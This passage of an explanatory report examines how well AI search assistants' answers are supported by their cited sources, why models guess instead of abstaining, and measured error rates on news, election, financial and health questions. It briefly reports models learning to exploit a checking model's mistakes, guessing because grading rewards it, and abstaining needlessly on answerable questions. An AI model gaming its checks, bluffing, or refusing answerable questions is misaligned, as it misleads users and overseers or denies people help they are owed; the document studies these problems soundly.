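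Whichever comparison is fairer, better sources may do little to improve support for an answer's claims. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of an overview's sources and the support for its claims were "largely independent". This makes sense, because the search determines which pages the model gets, while support depends on what the model writes. For example, a model can summarise an unreliable travel blog accurately but misreport what the passport office's website says.

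Better sources alone are therefore unlikely to fix both problems. Suppose the sources are right about 90 per cent of claims, the assistant reports them faithfully 89 per cent of the time, and the two are independent. Then about 80 per cent of claims are both true and supported. Making the sources 99 per cent accurate raises this to 88 per cent. Perfect sources would raise it to 89 per cent, and only more faithful reporting could raise it further.

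Better support may not make answers more accurate either. Agnoli and colleagues graded the health overviews against physician-written criteria and found almost no correlation (0.01) between the scores and the share of supported statements. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. The researchers suggest that the web pages may be outdated or contradict medical consensus, that the model may answer mostly from its weights, or that it may write the answer first and look for matching links afterwards.

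Another possible explanation is how the overviews were graded. Omissions accounted for 89 per cent of the accuracy points they lost, and a missing statement can't count as unsupported. A test that grades each claim separately is better suited to finding a connection.

### Support in chat assistants

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They used conversations donated by 613 people, and also put 1,000 of those users' prompts to models from the same companies. They had records of the pages each search returned, so they could also look for support in pages an answer didn't cite.

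The citation right after a claim supported it in 30 to 46 per cent of cases, depending on the assistant and the setting. Pages cited elsewhere in the answer supported many other claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14 to 53 per cent of claims had support only in pages that the search had returned but the answer didn't cite, so a user who followed the links wouldn't find the evidence. At least 15 to 20 per cent of claims had no support in any page the researchers could check.

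Claims without any support were the least accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them and 3.33 for claims supported only by an uncited page. A missing citation is therefore a much weaker sign of error than missing evidence. A language model gave these scores, which were within one point of human raters' scores only about 70 per cent of the time, so small differences mean little.

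SourceCheckup, an automated check of medical answers, was published in *Nature Communications* in April 2025 and covered several older models with web access. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Xu and colleagues cite it as evidence of high failure rates in other AI systems. These figures count a response as a failure if even one statement in it lacks support, whereas the 11 per cent figure for AI Overviews counts individual claims. Counted by response, 58 per cent of the AI Overviews failed.

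The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could identify a news article and link to it (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025). The researchers gave eight tools an excerpt from each of 200 articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

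The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries. Perplexity did best, with 37 per cent wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94 per cent. Grok 3 gave links to error pages for 154 of its 200 prompts. Some tools linked to copies on sites such as Yahoo News instead of the original articles. Agreements with publishers didn't guarantee accuracy. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner had a content partnership with OpenAI.

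The researchers ran each query only once, in February 2025, and few people ask an assistant to identify the source of a stray paragraph, so the results are weak evidence of how today's assistants perform in ordinary use. Amani and colleagues classified only 1 to 2 per cent of links as invented. The two studies' tasks differ too much to measure the improvement by comparing their figures, but invented links now seem to be a much smaller problem than real links that don't support the claim.

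### Citing exact passages

An assistant can cite an exact passage instead of a whole page. Many of Google's links already do this by including a few words of the passage in the web address, which makes the browser jump to it. If the passport answer links to the words "$95 for adults applying by post", the reader can see at once that the fee depends on how they apply.

Exact passages also make automatic checks easier. A simple program can confirm that the quoted words appear on the page, which catches invented quotations without another AI model. The assistant can store the passage with the date, so a later change to the page doesn't make an accurate answer look unfounded.

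A real quotation may not support the claim next to it. Oumi assessed only overviews whose links all pointed to passages it could find, and a third of the claims still lacked support. Linking to passages makes such failures easier to notice but doesn't prevent them.

### Checking claims before display

An assistant can also check its own draft before anyone sees it. It splits the draft into claims and compares each with the cited text, then removes or rewrites any that fail, or searches for a better source. Researchers check finished answers in much the same way, so the error rates of their checks give an idea of how well an assistant's own check could work.

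Take 1,000 cited statements like those that Agnoli and colleagues collected, and suppose the assistant removes every one that HallOumi rejects.

| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Supported statements | 567 | 432 |
| Unsupported statements | 433 | 39 |
| Share supported | 57% | 92% |

The share of supported statements rises sharply, but the check also removes 135 of them, nearly a quarter of the total. Some of these could be warnings, such as advice to see a doctor if a symptom gets worse. Rewriting failed statements would lose less than deleting them. The developer could also make the check more lenient, but that would let more unsupported statements through. The estimate is rough because it assumes that HallOumi does as well on all statements as on the 100 that people judged, only 33 of which were unsupported.

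Speed is another constraint. Agnoli and colleagues needed about a week to check 3,474 overviews on a single consumer graphics card, roughly three minutes each. Google has far better hardware, but someone who searches for a passport fee expects an answer within a second or two. A company could run the full check only on subjects where mistakes are dangerous, such as drug doses.

Even a perfect check of this kind tests only whether the sources support the answer, so it would pass an answer that repeats an error from the passport office's own page. To catch such an error, the assistant would need to compare the answer with something else, such as the vetted medical database that Alber and colleagues used.

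### Training models to cite

Developers can also train a model to cite more accurately, for example by rewarding it when a checking model finds that the cited passage supports the claim. In 2025, Huang and colleagues trained small models to cite from memory, and these models cited more reliably than GPT-4.1, which is some evidence that training helps.

A model rewarded for supported statements may learn to copy easy sentences from the page and leave out anything difficult, such as the exceptions to a fee. It may also learn to exploit the checking model's mistakes. HallOumi accepted about 9 per cent of unsupported statements, and a model rewarded for passing its check could produce more of the kind it accepts. The developer should therefore measure the results with a different checking model or with human reviewers.

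Rewarding correct answers alone may not improve support at all, as Oumi's small comparison of Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 suggests.

Training could also improve a model's citations without making its answers depend on them. If a model answers from its weights and then looks for a page that agrees, training may just make it better at finding such pages. A developer can test for this by removing every passage that gives the passport fee from the model's input and asking the question again. If the model still answers $95 with the same confidence, its answer probably didn't depend on the page it cited, and it may keep answering $95 after the fee on that page changes.

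## What an assistant does when its sources are silent

Someone who loses a passport on holiday may ask an assistant what a replacement costs at a small consulate that the official fee page doesn't list. The fifth premise of the argument for grounding is that the assistant will then decline to answer.

The assistant has four options. It can abstain, which leaves the traveller to make a phone call or search again. It can run another search itself, perhaps for the consulate's own website. That takes a few more seconds and helps if the consulate has published its fee, but otherwise the assistant again risks taking its answer from a poor page. It can answer from memory and say so, which gives the traveller an estimate and lets them judge how far to trust it. Or it can answer from memory without saying so. This is the most convenient option if the figure is right, but if it is wrong, the traveller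 may turn up with too little money because they had no reason to check.

### Why true training data still leads to false statements

Some of a model's false answers repeat falsehoods in its training data, but a model would make mistakes even if every document were true, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

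A model can learn to spell from examples because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern connects a person's name to their birthday. If the date isn't in the training data, or appears there too rarely for the model to retain it, the 364 wrong dates are about as plausible to the model as the right one.

To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues treat the language model as a judge of statements. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff, and rejects it otherwise. They then imagine testing the judge on a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and prove that

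error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ.

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of possible false ones, so V/E is tiny for birthdays. The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ, at the cutoff, from those of real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. If the judge does no better than chance on unknown birthdays, it is wrong half the time, and nearly every such birthday the model writes will be false.

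For facts such as birthdays, the share that appear exactly once in the training data gives a rough minimum for a pretrained model's error rate. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations that occurred only once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample had missed. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the data appear once, many other birthdays probably don't appear at all, and the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. It gives a date anyway because it imitates text in which people state birthdays.

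The theory doesn't explain every invented fact. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to neural networks storing titles less well than databases do. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, also had an odd definition of truth. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, it defined facts as whatever the source documents could contain. By that standard, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia left out. The 2025 version instead assumes that the training documents are all true.

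The result also applies only to models that have just finished pretraining. A program that used a list of stored answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to anything they didn't cover, would never make this kind of mistake. Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues also had to explain why such training often fails to do so.

### How grading rewards guessing

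Kalai and colleagues attribute this to developers choosing and tuning models with tests that treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

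The paper's later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of difficult factual questions that Oumi also used.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

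A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini's score when it had to guess shows that it had at least as much knowledge. But guessing added nearly ten wrong answers for every extra right one, which few people would want from an assistant.

Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If a search finds nothing useful, the same grading still gives the model no points for saying so and some chance of a point for inventing an answer.

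Kalai and colleagues prove that this grading rewards guessing, but they didn't train the same model under two grading schemes to measure how many false answers the incentive causes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that what developers reward matters. A moderate reward for saying "I don't know" during training cut wrong answers without badly reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

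### A scoring rule with a penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test will score it, including a penalty for errors. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0. Multiplying by (1 − t) turns the condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only if it is more than t confident.

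With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) If a model is 80 per cent confident, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70 per cent, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. At 75 per cent, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Setting t to 0 removes the penalty and leaves ordinary accuracy scoring, while at t = 0.9 an error loses 9 points.

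Under the 0.75 rule, the answers in the table's first two rows would average −2.10 points for o4-mini and −0.46 for GPT-5-mini, while a program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0. Neither model had been told of a penalty.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams. The proposal is new in that it states the penalty in the question and adds it to the tests that developers already compete on. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this precaution lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would drop it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the same precaution raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55.

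Choosing t is the harder problem for a consumer assistant, because people don't state a threshold when they ask a question. A wrong guess at an acronym does little harm, but a wrong drug dose could be disastrous. If a developer judged a wrong dose to be 99 times as bad as a right one is good, t would be 0.99. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the right penalty depends on the situation and is difficult to agree on.

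### Whether models follow the rule

Stating a penalty works only if models respond to it. The four leading models mostly abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without answering twice as a precaution.

Small models do worse. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When he added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", average abstention at a confidence threshold of 0.75 rose from 20 to 91 per cent. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than 1 percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less. Some also declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed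 the same.

The models might have failed because they couldn't estimate their own chance of being right, so Moon also gave them the probability. If a candidate answer is given as 80 per cent likely to be right, a model should give it when the threshold is 0.5 and withhold it when the threshold is 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. They were responding to the option to abstain, not to the threshold, so a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is weighing its confidence.

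Larger models have a usable measure of their own uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence, measured from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, predicted its abstentions far better than question difficulty did. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering hard questions as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose, even though their reported confidence, which hardly changed, gave them the information they needed to abstain.

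A developer can instead have a separate program compare the model's confidence with the threshold. In Moon's tests, this beat the models' own decisions at t = 0.5. But the program first needs data on how a model's confidence relates to its accuracy. When Moon took that data from one collection of quiz questions and used the program on another, it did worse at t = 0.75 than simply giving the model the option to abstain. A threshold tuned on questions about passports might likewise fail on questions about medicines.

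### Judging whether the passages are enough

Besides its confidence, an assistant with retrieval can consider whether the passages contain an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of passages sufficient if someone could construct a plausible and definite answer to the question from them. The reader may have to combine passages, but mustn't have to guess at a missing link. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if another passage mentions that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

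This definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so an assistant can apply it while the user waits. For the same reason, a passage can be sufficient and still be wrong, like the one from the travel blog that lists $80.

Joren and colleagues used a Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to classify whether sources contained enough information to answer a question, giving it written instructions and one worked example. Its labels matched human labels on 93 per cent of 115 difficult cases. The researchers then used it to sort questions from three collections and looked at how several models answered them.

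Adding passages made the models abstain less. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages but on only 18.6 per cent with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1 to 52 per cent, and GPT-4o's from 34.4 to 31.2 per cent. Much of this was an improvement, because models should abstain less when the passages contain the answer, and overall accuracy rose. But when the passages were insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained. They therefore answered some questions wrongly that they would have declined to answer without passages.

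Joren and colleagues suggest that giving a model any passages at all may make it more confident. If so, an assistant that would otherwise have said it didn't know a consular fee could invent one when given a page about ordinary passport fees. Giving models passages on unrelated subjects would test this, since those passages can't help answer the question.

Abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the models were still right 35 to 62 per cent of the time in those cases. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In other cases the passages supplied one fact and the model supplied the other from its training. For example, the passages might list a film's actresses, and the model would add which part one of them played in a television series.

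Joren and colleagues combined a judgement of whether the sources contained enough to answer the question with the model's own confidence, and had the system abstain when the two together predicted a wrong answer. Among the questions the system did answer, the share it got right rose by 2 to 10 per cent. Training models on examples whose answer was "I don't know" worked less well, because the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

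These are models from 2024, and newer ones may behave better. Clear instructions can also help. In a small test, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that telling GPT-4o to abstain when it lacked evidence eliminated its unsupported answers, though the model also declined 10 per cent of the questions it could have answered.

### Labelling answers from memory

An assistant can label an answer that comes from its general knowledge so that it doesn't appear to be sourced. Kelly, Noctor and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Custom AI Chatbot for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, built a chatbot for patients that does this. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and three documents: a booklet for patients and two guides for health professionals. Its instructions required it to end each answer by naming the document, section and page it had used. If it found nothing in the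 documents, it had to state that the information came from its general knowledge, "so I can't be certain that it's clinically valid".

Two diabetes specialists assessed its answers to 44 questions.

| Answer based on | Fully appropriate | Partly appropriate | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The documents | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| General knowledge, with the label | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The label was informative, since 94 per cent of the sourced answers were fully appropriate but only half of the labelled ones were. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few questions. The chatbot also didn't omit the label from answers that needed it. A researcher found the information in the documents for all 32 sourced answers, although two gave the wrong page or section.

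The one inappropriate answer was about whether an artificial pancreas is the same as an insulin pump. The search had returned passages on insulin injections and end-of-life care, so the model answered from memory. It described pumps as devices that patients adjust by hand, but most pumps now adjust the dose automatically. This is a typical failure of parametric knowledge, but the label at least warned the patient that the answer might be wrong.

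But the same warning also appeared under a good answer about the pneumococcal vaccine. A patient who ignored every labelled answer would have avoided six flawed answers but also missed six good ones. A more useful label would give the reason for the doubt, for example that the technology changes quickly and the model's information may be out of date.

The chatbot's instructions also required it to say when it didn't have an answer, but it answered all 44 questions. In effect, it labelled answers instead of withholding them. That may be reasonable for general education about diabetes, but it would be riskier for questions about insulin doses.

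The risk of giving a labelled answer depends on whether people heed the label. Suppose an unlabelled wrong answer loses 3 points, so the assistant should be 75 per cent confident before answering. If half of users see the label and check before acting, a labelled wrong answer loses 1.5 points on average, and the threshold falls to 1.5/2.5, or 60 per cent, ignoring the time they spend checking. If nobody heeds the label, the threshold stays at 75 per cent. Kelly and colleagues had specialists judge the answers, so their study didn't measure how patients respond to the warning. Kalai and colleagues note that some users disregard such warnings, and suggest that withholding a doubtful answer may be better in many applications.

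Labels and abstentions also show developers where their sources have gaps. Kelly and colleagues propose collecting, with users' consent, the questions the chatbot answered from general knowledge, so health educators can add the missing material.

### Abstaining too often

An assistant also fails its user if it declines a question that its sources answer. If the fee page lists $95 and the assistant replies that it can't find the fee, the applicant has to look it up by hand. Someone who gets no answer to a health question may turn to a worse source or give up.

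This kind of error is easy to miss because many tests count only ungrounded answers. In *PEN-STACK*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) gave three models 40 tasks in designing changes to the human genome, which together required 240 figures that only specialised software could calculate. Without the software or any warning, the models invented at least 97 per cent of the figures. With the software, none of them invented anything, but the two larger models obtained 81 and 84 per cent of the figures, while the smallest obtained only 27 per cent.

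All three models would score perfectly on a count of invented figures. The two larger models would also score perfectly without software, when they were only told not to make anything up, even though they then had no proper way to supply any figures.

Suppose four assistants each answer 100 questions, and their sources settle 80 of them.

| Assistant | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Ungrounded answers | Score at t = 0.75 |
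|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Overcautious | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Well judged | 78 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 72 |
| Never abstains | 83 | 17 | 0 | 20 | 32 |

Ranking assistants by how few ungrounded answers they give puts the useless assistant level with the overcautious one, and both ahead of the well-judged one. Ranking them by accuracy puts the assistant that never abstains first. The scoring rule favours the well-judged assistant because it penalises wrong answers and gives a point for each right one, so an assistant misses a point each time it abstains needlessly.

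Even this score merges two problems that need different fixes, so a developer should also report how many answerable questions the assistant declined and how many unanswerable ones it answered. GOV.UK Chat, for example, didn't answer 12 per cent of the questions within its scope. That could be good judgement or excessive caution, depending on how many of those questions could be answered from the official guidance.

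Training can make a model abstain too often. Moon cites work in which models trained with abstention as an option ended up always abstaining, and a test in which GPT-4o declined 47 per cent of questions even though it was told to answer whenever it was at least 10 per cent confident.

An assistant can often give a partial answer when its sources don't support a full one. For the lost passport, it could give the ordinary fee of $95, say that the official page lists no fee for replacements abroad, and link to the consulate's contact details. A grader that recognises only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions would probably score this reply the same as "I don't know", although it is far more useful to the traveller.

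## Accuracy when a billion people ask

An assistant that got the passport fee wrong once in a thousand answers would seem almost flawless to anyone who used it, but if a billion people asked, a million of them would get the wrong fee.

Consumer assistants now have about a billion users. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September, OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion, most of them presumably on ChatGPT. PPC Land reported in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The two figures aren't comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month counts towards Google's monthly figure but towards OpenAI's figure in only one week of that month.

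Tests of ordinary size can't rule out error rates that are low but would still produce millions of wrong answers. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 test questions without a mistake. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. A perfect score is therefore compatible with 3 million wrong answers in every billion, even if the test questions are a random sample of what people ask.

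People ask a consumer assistant about their own town, their own illness and this week's news, in their own words. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 1,000 adults wrote their own prompts asking for advice on spending and investing. The advice improved when the researchers used more structured prompts, so a test with carefully worded questions may overstate how well an assistant serves the public.

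### Wrong answers per hour

Google's AI Overviews are the easiest case to estimate. Google handles over 5 trillion searches a year, and Oumi's test found a wrong answer in 9 per cent of overviews. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumes that half of all searches show an overview and arrives at about 225 billion wrong summaries a year. The hourly figure is

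5 trillion × share of searches with an overview × 0.09 / 8,760 hours.

The share of searches that show an AI Overview makes a large difference. Particle.news' *Google AI Overviews Halve Clicks as Google and Pew Disagree on Impact* reports that the Pew Research Center tracked 68,879 searches by 900 American adults in March 2025 and found overviews on 18 per cent of them. A year later, Xu and colleagues found overviews on 13.7 per cent of trending searches.

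| Share of searches with an overview | Where the share comes from | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Upper limit | 51 million |
| 50% | Chandler's assumption | 26 million |
| 18% | Pew, March 2025 | 9 million |
| 13.7% | Trending US searches, spring 2026 | 7 million |

Even the lowest figure is uncertain, because the 9 per cent comes from SimpleQA's difficult questions. If the error rate on everyday searches were 2 per cent, the last row would fall to about 1.6 million. The figure would be higher if false remarks elsewhere in an overview also counted. Trending searches in the United States may also trigger overviews more or less often than other searches worldwide.

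The total also gives a wrong film date the same weight as a wrong drug dose. Researchers have to test accuracy in particular subjects to learn which errors matter.

### Questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest such tests with the BBC and published it as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages, between 24 May and 10 June 2025. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. The questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", came from real searches. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

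"News Integrity in AI Assistants", a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of the assistants' answers to news questions. For accuracy, "significant" meant that an error could materially mislead the reader. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31 per cent of answers, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. In one answer, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

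The title of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), overstates the results. The study also counted accurate answers with no links as having a significant issue, although a missing link doesn't misrepresent the news. Gemini also raised the average, with significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with 30 to 37 per cent for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34 per cent.

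The journalists may have been strict because they worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants used, and those organisations want more control over that use. But the broadcasters also made the test easier by choosing questions they had published material on, and by lifting the technical blocks that many of them use to keep AI companies off their sites.

The BBC had run a similar test on its own about six months earlier. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 per cent in that test to 37 per cent in the BBC's part of the later data. The samples were small, at 362 and 237 answers, and the first test used paid versions of some assistants. The EBU hoped to repeat the research regularly, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that it was still relying on the 2025 figures in July 2026.

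Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a later test of newer models by other researchers. Over two weeks in February 2026, the researchers wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC stories and put them to six chatbots in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 per cent right and Grok 4 got 95.0 per cent. When the chatbots had to answer in their own words, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points, which would put the best of them at roughly 80 per cent.

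Over 70 per cent of the errors began with the search. Either the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, or it answered from a page on the same subject with different facts. When it found the right source, it almost always gave the right answer. So for short factual questions about recent news, the second premise of the argument for grounding fails much more often than the fourth.

Accuracy dropped sharply when a question contained a small mistake, such as a quotation attributed to the wrong person. Four leading models had scored between 88 and 96 per cent on ordinary questions about the United States and Canada. With the mistakes added, Grok 4 scored 70 per cent and GPT-5 scored 19 per cent. Noticing the mistake didn't guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 per cent of the mistakes but answered only 55 per cent of the questions correctly. People often misremember names and dates,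 so this weakness probably affects many more users than a test with error-free questions suggests.

### Election rules in ten states

American voting rules are a hard test of grounding because they differ from state to state and can change between elections. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models on these rules in June 2026, with web search enabled: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. They wrote 15 ordinary questions and five leading ones based on disputed claims for each of ten states, and asked each model every question in English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers.

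On the ordinary questions in English, 71 per cent of answers were accurate and complete. Another 16 per cent were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. About 12 per cent were outdated or false. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 per cent of its answers accurate and complete, followed by Gemini with 84 per cent. The other four scored between 61 and 66 per cent.

Many of the errors came from rules that had changed. In Arizona, officials contact a voter whose signature on a postal ballot doesn't match their records, and the voter has a few days to resolve the mismatch. Five of the six models gave the limit as five business days after the election in at least one language, but for 2026 it was five calendar days. Election Day was Tuesday 3 November, so the real deadline was Sunday the 8th. A voter who trusted the answer could have turned up on Tuesday the 10th and lost their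 vote.

No model scored above 70 per cent in Arizona, which de la Fuente and colleagues take as a sign that current information was hard for all of them to find. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30 to 83 per cent, so the information was evidently available there and some models used it much better than others.

Citing official sources did not guarantee accuracy. Government sites made up 95 per cent of GPT-5.5's citations but only 38 per cent of Gemini's, and these were the two most accurate models. Answers without citations were much worse: only about a third were complete, probably because the model hadn't searched.

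The models were better at rejecting false claims. When asked leading questions in English, they refuted the claim 91 per cent of the time and affirmed it about 1 per cent of the time. Fact-checkers have written a great deal about past election fraud claims, so the models may not do as well with a new rumour in one county.

The team chose states with recent rule changes or controversies, so the results are worse than a national average would be. They asked each question only once, and reached five of the models through developer interfaces, which may lack the consumer apps' election safeguards. The States United Democracy Center separately tested the free version of ChatGPT and Google's AI search in six swing states, according to CyberScoop, and found improvements between autumn 2025 and the following winter. Even so, the two tools directed voters to their state's official election website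 less than half the time.

### Questions about money and health

The highest failure rate comes from *Artificial Authority*, a September 2026 report by Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advice firms. Saturn put 121 questions on subjects such as pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax to 18 models, five times each (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*). Excluding one retired model, 57 per cent of the answers failed.

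To pass, an answer had to include every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. This standard produces high failure rates even when most of the content is right. If an answer needs six items and the model has an independent 87 per cent chance of including each one, it passes 0.87⁶ ≈ 43 per cent of the time, which is the pass rate Saturn found. With 15 items, it would pass 12 per cent of the time, which happens to match Saturn's result for hard questions.

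More than half of the failures were omissions. Invented rules accounted for 6.1 per cent of failures and outdated guidance for 2.3 per cent. Together, these two types of failure affected about 5 per cent of all answers. Omissions can still be expensive, for example if someone learns about a tax allowance but not the deadline for claiming it.

Saturn profits if people distrust general-purpose chatbots, but that interest is less likely to have biased its comparison between models. Free models failed 63 per cent of the time, paid ones 49 per cent, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, 39 per cent. People who can't afford an adviser are also the most likely to use a free model.

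Tiller and colleagues published the best-known medical test of 2026 in *BMJ Open* in April, but they collected the answers in February 2025, so the results describe much older assistants. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) reports that 49.6 per cent of answers were problematic, 30 per cent somewhat and 19.6 per cent highly.

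The team designed the questions to push the models towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports much better results for newer models answering patient-style questions about respiratory illness. Of ChatGPT-5.5's 150 answers, 88 per cent were clinically acceptable, compared with 81 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 74 per cent for Grok 4.1. Major factual errors appeared in 2.7, 5.3 and 7.3 per cent of their answers, respectively.

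*The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) quotes OpenAI's figure of over 230 million people who use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week. If each asked one question and the 2.7 per cent rate of major factual errors held, about 6 million people a week would get an answer with such an error. The rate comes from only four bad answers, so the true number could be anywhere from about 2 million to 15 million, even if lung patients' questions were typical of all health questions.

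### Why the rates range from 9 to 57 per cent

These tests differ mainly in what they count as a failure. Most also include a narrower measure, on which their results are much closer together.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Failure rate | Narrower measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi's test of AI Overviews | The answer to the question is wrong | 9% | None |
| Respiratory test | The answer isn't clinically acceptable | 12–26% | Major factual error: 3–7% |
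| De la Fuente and colleagues, in English | Incomplete, outdated or false | 29% | Outdated or false: 12% |
| EBU and BBC | Any significant issue, including missing links | 45% | Significant accuracy issue: 20% |
| BMJ Group | Could lead to ineffective treatment or harm | 50% | Highly problematic: 20% |
| Randall, on Saturn's test | Any required item is missing or wrong | 57% | Invented or outdated rule: about 5% |

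One answer could pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose an assistant replies that an adult passport costs $95, gives no link, and doesn't mention that the applicant must enclose a photograph. Oumi would count the answer as correct. The EBU's journalists would record a significant sourcing issue. The election team would probably mark it incomplete, because an application without a photograph would be sent back. Saturn would fail it if its list included the photograph.

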